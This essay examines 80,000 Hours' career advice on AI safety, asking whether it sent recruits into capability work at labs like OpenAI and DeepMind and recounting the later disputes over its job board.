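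In its review of 2019, 80,000 Hours also admitted that it had not made clear enough that there were high-impact jobs outside EA organisations. Staff had noticed the problem the year before and written a post about it, but complaints on the EA Forum continued. They thought they should have published more short pieces and discussed the subject on the podcast. They later recorded episodes about it and expanded the job board, almost entirely with vacancies outside the movement.

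That was useful for people interested in policy or biology. It helped less with technical AI safety, where there were very few jobs and most were already at companies and universities.

### Who is in short supply now

The same argument came up again in 2026, when the field was much larger. In a discussion called *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, one participant reasoned that if a cause needs more people but its organisations can't absorb them, the real shortage is of management. They asked why funders were not spending more on middle managers, training and help for new staff. If the problem was urgent over the next five to ten years, they expected organisations to hire as aggressively as technology companies did during the COVID-19 pandemic, and to train strong candidates who were not yet a perfect fit.

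The question about managers is a good one, but the comparison with technology companies is weaker. A company can put many new programmers to work on products that already exist, while a small safety group may have only two or three people who know what is worth trying next. That shortage becomes less of an excuse as the field gets older. In 2017 there were almost no experienced safety researchers to supervise newcomers, but some of the people who entered the field then have now been in it for nearly ten years.

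Clay (2025), in *AI Safety’s Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, argued that the field also needs people who do not do research, and that most of its training programmes are for researchers. If so, those programmes are a poor way to choose people for other jobs. This fits the 2018 survey, in which nearly twice as many respondents wanted operations staff or managers for their own organisation as wanted AI expertise.

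John Teichman's interviews with employers suggested that they increasingly want experienced researchers. A new graduate in 2026 may therefore find the jobs open to graduates very hard to get, even though AI safety is short of people.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours suggested that employers publish their usual ratio of applicants to hires so that people could plan. Separate ratios for junior researchers, research leads and operations staff would be even more useful, because Maya, the mathematics graduate, could then tell whether a safety team that says it is desperate to hire wants another mathematician or more operations staff.

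## Did the advice supply staff to the companies building risky AI?

The advice supplied some staff to these companies. OpenAI and DeepMind badly wanted people with the skills 80,000 Hours recommended, and both were trying to build the kind of AI that the charity thought might be dangerous. 80,000 Hours staff knew this and still helped people get jobs there, mainly in safety and policy.

Critics think 80,000 Hours' career advice may have increased the risk it was supposed to reduce. They argue that it persuaded able people to learn machine learning and pointed them towards the leading labs, where some joined teams that did not work on safety. The critics say these recruits helped the labs make AI more powerful, either through their own work or by making a lab look responsible enough to attract others, and that the faster progress left safety researchers less time. The advice would have done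 more harm than good if that lost time mattered more than the recruits' safety work.

### What 80,000 Hours recommended

Robert Wiblin ended his July 2017 interview with Dario Amodei by telling listeners that 80,000 Hours was coaching people to get jobs at places like OpenAI. He seems to have meant safety jobs like Amodei's, but only two of OpenAI's roughly 55 staff were on the safety team. The following April, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, Jack Clark (2018), wrote in testimony for a congressional hearing that much of the company's research was about pushing the frontiers of what AI could do.

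Amodei advised listeners to choose industrial labs over a lifetime in academia, though he admitted he was biased. The labs had more computing power, and he thought they had recently done the most groundbreaking work. When 80,000 Hours promoted its 2018 interview with Jan Leike, it called DeepMind "the world's leading AI team".

Most of the jobs in Catherine Olsson's 2018 engineering guide were on safety teams. But she told 80,000 Hours readers who could not get a safety job to consider any job that would give them relevant experience, and to move into safety later. She mentioned ordinary research engineering posts at AI labs, and one-year training programmes at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft. A reader who followed this advice could spend a year or more making AI more capable.

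The written advice contained little warning that it might supply staff to companies building risky AI. In its 2017 review of machine learning PhDs, 80,000 Hours warned that highly intelligent software with the wrong goals could be catastrophic, but its list of the degree's downsides did not mention that graduates might help develop such software sooner.

Podcast listeners heard more about the problem. Olsson warned about it in 2018. In 80,000 Hours' 2019 episode *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, Wiblin asked OpenAI's policy staff how their employer might make things worse. So 80,000 Hours staff knew of the objection, but someone who read only the guide could easily have missed it. 80,000 Hours later added a note to the guide saying that working at a leading AI lab might cause harm.

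By 2021 the charity's *AI safety researcher career review* gave another reason for recommending non-safety teams, which was that people who understood the risks could promote concern for safety there, especially if they became managers.

The charity published no figures on how many readers took non-safety jobs at labs, or how many of them later moved into safety. It mostly publicised cases of people who had gone into safety or policy.

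### The objection in 2017

In April 2017, Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI was bad for safety whether or not its research led towards superintelligence.

If OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, the presence of a second strong lab made a race with DeepMind more likely. A lab with a comfortable lead has time to check its work, but one that expects a rival to overtake it may skip the checks. OpenAI also published its results, which could help other groups that cared less about safety. If its research did not lead towards superintelligence, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and talented people away from organisations such as MIRI that worked on the real problem.

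Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research was largely irrelevant to superintelligence. That now looks wrong because OpenAI became one of the leading developers of general-purpose AI, which makes his argument about racing more important.

Several people disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already had large research groups, so OpenAI had not turned a monopoly into a race. Another thought DeepMind had done far more to start a race, because its AlphaGo program had caught the attention of governments in Asia by beating the world's best Go players.

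Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, admitted that it was not yet investing much in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He agreed that more groups are harder to coordinate, but thought Hoffman exaggerated the effect and that a well-intentioned newcomer might just as easily improve cooperation. He was not worried about OpenAI publishing its results, because he thought future progress would depend much more on hardware and researchers. This is a good defence of publishing, but it makes the supply of researchers, which 80,000 Hours was trying to increase, more important.

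Sarah Constantin came closest to criticising the career advice itself. She worried that OpenAI's prominence made safety look like a painless extension of a machine learning career, in which someone could do a PhD, work at a big company, move into safety and move back. People had an obvious incentive to believe this, because it let them work on the most important problem without professional sacrifice. She expected the hardest part of safety to require entirely new fields of mathematics or computer science.

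Two months later, 80,000 Hours recommended much the same route and presented the well-paid alternatives in industry as an advantage. So far, powerful AI has come from ordinary machine learning, which weakens Constantin's objection.

The defenders also thought that safety needed credibility. Jeffrey Ladish argued that AI researchers would listen to people who had made real progress in machine learning, and that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute could not earn that kind of respect. This was a reasonable argument for having safety researchers at OpenAI, but a weaker one for sending people to teams with no connection to safety, unless those people became influential and still cared about the risks when they did.

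### Would the labs have hired someone else?

Hoffman himself remarked that if OpenAI had not existed, its researchers would presumably have done AI research elsewhere. That is plausible for people already in the field, but less so for people whom 80,000 Hours persuaded to enter it, such as Zac Kenton, who had planned to stay in theoretical physics. If a lab hires a former physicist and the runner-up for the job joins another lab, the industry has gained a researcher.

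The more credit the charity deserves for bringing somebody into AI, the less it can say that the person would have worked on AI anyway.

The runner-up might also have been worse at the job. The review of machine learning PhDs reported that companies buying AI start-ups mainly for their staff since 2014 had paid a median of $2.5 million per employee. Companies rarely pay that much for people they can easily replace. Amodei had also said that OpenAI's safety team lacked very strong machine learning talent. This evidence made the careers look valuable, but it also undermines the claim that it made no difference who took the jobs.

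80,000 Hours now rejects this claim too. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that a job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. It adds that fast hiring and high salaries suggest that a shortage of talent is holding the companies back, and that doing harmful work is wrong by common-sense morality even if someone else would do it.

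A better defence is that one person makes little difference in such a big industry. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job making AI more capable, and 11 replied. One pointed out that NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, had around 6,000 authors in 2021, so an extra person would increase the number by about one part in 6,000. The respondent thought the benefit of one more experienced person who cared about safety was probably much larger.

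### How much time could the recruits have cost?

Whether faster progress does harm depends partly on when people can do the important safety work. Amodei told 80,000 Hours that his own research might speed up AI "a little bit", though he thought the effect was probably minor. He agreed that, considering safety alone, more time is always better, but said some of the hardest problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI. If so, a delay would only postpone the rush. Wiblin compared this to a student who always writes an essay the night before the deadline and gains nothing from an extension.

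One of the anonymous experts thought that some problems take many years to solve no matter when people start. In the expert's example, a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has 5 years after inventing AGI before somebody causes a catastrophe. Researchers could solve half of the problem in those 5 years, so they would need to have already spent 10 years solving the other half. If AGI arrived a year earlier than planned, they would lose a twentieth of the solution, whereas on Amodei's assumption they might lose almost nothing.

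A rough calculation shows how much harm the recruits might have done if time does matter. Suppose the advice brought ten people into leading labs for ten years each, in an industry of 6,000 researchers, and that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. Suppose also that the safety field has 300 people, each of whom loses whatever time the recruits take away.

| Each recruit speeds up AI as much as | AGI arrives earlier by | Work the safety field loses |
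|---|---|---|
| A tenth of an average researcher | 15 hours | 0.5 person-years |
| 1 average researcher | 6 days | 5 person-years |
| 4 average researchers | 24 days | 20 person-years |
| 20 average researchers | 4 months | 100 person-years |

If all ten work on safety for the full ten years, they contribute 100 person-years of safety work. Each of them would have to speed up AI as much as 20 average researchers to cancel that out, which seems unlikely for someone on a safety team. If they spend eight years in ordinary research jobs and only the last two on safety, they contribute 20 person-years, and each would have to speed up AI only as much as four average researchers to cancel that out. A strong engineer at a leading lab, with far more computing power than most conference authors, could easily do that.

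This crude calculation probably exaggerates how much progress depends on headcount, since money and chips matter too, and it leaves out the investment and competition that an impressive result can attract. It also treats every year of safety work as equally useful. But it suggests that the objection is much stronger against taking a non-safety job as preparation than against taking a safety job.

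Safety jobs can also speed up AI. Olsson recommended a vacancy on OpenAI's safety team to software engineers, and the job included collecting data for larger language models. The experiment that had people teach a simulated robot to do a backflip used an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours says this technique has helped people control models but has also arguably sped up the field. It guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but admits that people disagree strongly about which research does.

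A team's name is therefore an imperfect guide. Another anonymous expert suggested asking whether the work removes an obstacle to AGI, such as by making large models more efficient to train. By that test, most student projects do little to bring AGI closer.

Some people think that faster progress now could be safer later. Chips keep improving, so if researchers hold back for a few years, they may suddenly be able to build much larger systems, leaving everyone less time to adapt. One critic of 80,000 Hours replied that the labs' own orders are a major reason chip makers produce so many chips. If the critic is right, holding back would also slow progress in chips.

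To measure the net effect properly, someone would have to trace the people 80,000 Hours helped into labs, including those it never advised personally, and find out which teams they joined, what they would have done otherwise, and how many of those in preparatory jobs later moved to safety. Colleagues could estimate how much longer particular projects would have taken without these people, and outside researchers could judge the quality of their safety work. Ajeya Cotra's interviews about the charity's top plan changes show that some of this is feasible. Nobody can observe when AGI would have arrived without these people, so the answer would still depend on a model like the one above.

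### Could safety staff change a lab from inside?

The most ambitious attempt began in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations working only to reduce risk.

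Open Philanthropy planned to check whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but this proved hard to determine. One contributor to *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that it is generally difficult to show what would have happened on a board without a particular member.

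The people involved were also close. Amodei and Christiano both advised Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI, and they shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships. They may well have helped the partnership, but they also made it harder for outsiders to trust the judgement behind it.

In 2021 seven OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. He returned after employees threatened to leave, and most of the board was replaced.

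OpenAI had also publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control future, much more capable AI. The team reportedly never received that share. In spring 2024 several of its senior members resigned, complaining of a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. One of them was Leike, who had written the 2016 study plan for 80,000 Hours and later moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. If people that senior could not get the company to keep a promise to their own team, a junior engineer had little chance of changing its strategy.

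There is some evidence on the other side. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. Some of Anthropic's founders had learned at OpenAI how to run a leading lab. But they gained this influence by leaving to start a competitor, and Hoffman had warned in 2017 that adding competitors was dangerous.

People may also change their minds about the risks after joining a lab. One anonymous expert said they would not be surprised if someone went to a lab to learn skills, made friends there, and came to think the risks were exaggerated without ever hearing a good argument for that view. The expert advised anyone taking such a job to keep friends who still worried about AI.

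Access to the labs' technology is a stronger defence of the advice than influence over the labs' decisions. Researchers inside a leading company can use better models and more computing power than most people outside, even if its leaders ignore their opinions. This advantage has grown as experiments have become more expensive.

### The argument over the job board

The 80,000 Hours job board made the same dispute more concrete, because staff had to choose which jobs to advertise. They included some mainly because the jobs would build career capital, and a critic complained that readers could not tell which ones. In the critic's Twitter poll, 55% of 140 respondents said they had not known that the board listed some jobs for this reason and thought it was important. The poll reached people who followed EA discussions, so casual visitors probably knew even less.

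The critic accepted that someone might reasonably take a harmful job to do more good later, but thought it was wrong to send other people into harmful jobs without telling them. 80,000 Hours had explained that some employees might improve a company from inside, but a new employee would not learn from the company's job advert that they were supposed to do that.

Niel Bowerman replied that staff could not feasibly say how much they had listed each job for its direct impact and how much for career capital. The job board's manager said that every job offered some of both. Staff instead planned to mark the organisations they recommended most highly and rewrite their explanation of the listings. In September 2023 the critic considered the problem mostly solved.

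In 2023 a second critic emailed the charity about particular vacancies on its job board, including an IT support job at OpenAI and jobs for a technical product manager and a "prompt engineer and librarian" at Anthropic. The board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. When the critic published the complaint nine months later, staff had removed one of the jobs, and they soon removed the prompt engineering job too. They also restored links to their article on working at AI labs, having earlier added the links and then deleted them by accident.

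This critic also objected to technical safety research at the labs. The critic argued that it could do more harm than good by making the companies look careful, which would help them avoid strict regulation and recruit idealistic people. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours disagreed and said that even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best next step for some readers.

A commenter asked whether the critic would rather have the labs hire people who were less worried to work on safety. The critic said employees could help by restricting what AI systems were used for or exposing malpractice, but labs should not hire people for nearly ceremonial safety jobs. The commenter replied that even a powerless safety researcher could keep track of what a lab was doing and might become a whistleblower.

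The complaint about IT support jobs at OpenAI was convincing, since it is hard to see how that work would reduce the risk from AI. The wider claim is much harder to establish, because it would need evidence that safety teams persuade governments to regulate less and that the harm from this outweighs the value of their research.

In July 2024 another critic called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether, citing the company's broken promise about computing power and the agreements that had stopped former employees from criticising it. The critic argued that a few people might still do good there, but that they would need unusual skill and knowledge of the situation, which a public job board could not select for.

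The board's manager had also lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritize preventing a catastrophe. He replied that a listing was not an endorsement. Since the recent news, he said, the board had listed only OpenAI jobs in information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the company's advertised jobs. He added that even if OpenAI were reckless, it would be better for the world if nobody stole its models.

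The critic doubted that 80,000 Hours could recognise a real safety job, because OpenAI could call ordinary product work "alignment". The critic thought there was a 60% chance that one alignment vacancy on the job board was really a job making AI more capable. The manager relied mainly on OpenAI's description of each team. He would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goals became less focused on safety.

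Another commenter asked what good it did to list the jobs, whatever the value of the jobs themselves. The commenter argued that someone who first heard of OpenAI from the board was unlikely to contribute much to safety, while someone who was undecided might apply because 80,000 Hours seemed to approve. This is the best argument against the listings, although it applies less to security engineers, who may know about OpenAI without realising that it has useful work for them. A third commenter suggested a separate section for employers the charity did not endorse, but 80,000 Hours changed its disclaimers instead.

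### The advice now

80,000 Hours became more cautious about labs as these arguments went on. The original version of its article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that many jobs had a high potential for impact, but 80,000 Hours now says this only of some jobs. Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events since the first version had made staff more worried about the companies.

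The charity's current advice favours jobs in safety research, information security, some kinds of governance, and the design of company safety policies. It recommends avoiding most other jobs, including research on more powerful models, marketing and operations, unless readers have great confidence in the company's leaders. Many of the jobs Olsson suggested in 2018 as preparation for safety work are now among those readers should probably avoid. The charity is wary of people taking harmful jobs to build career capital but does not rule it out.

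It also advises people who join a lab to save money, keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit. It warns them to watch for changes in their job, because staff have heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied to work on safety.

The critic had considered the first complaint about the job board mostly resolved, but looked at the board again in August 2026 and once more called it misleading.

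80,000 Hours still thinks people inside the companies can make a difference. Its *What should you do next?* tells them they have influence "that may disappear soon" and gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees objected to the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two are about people who had left OpenAI: Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded a forecasting organisation. These two are better evidence that experience at a lab is valuable than that employees can influence the lab.

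Even OpenAI's senior safety staff could not make the company keep its promise about computing power, so someone considering a safety job at a lab should ask whether the research would be worth doing even if they influenced nothing else there.
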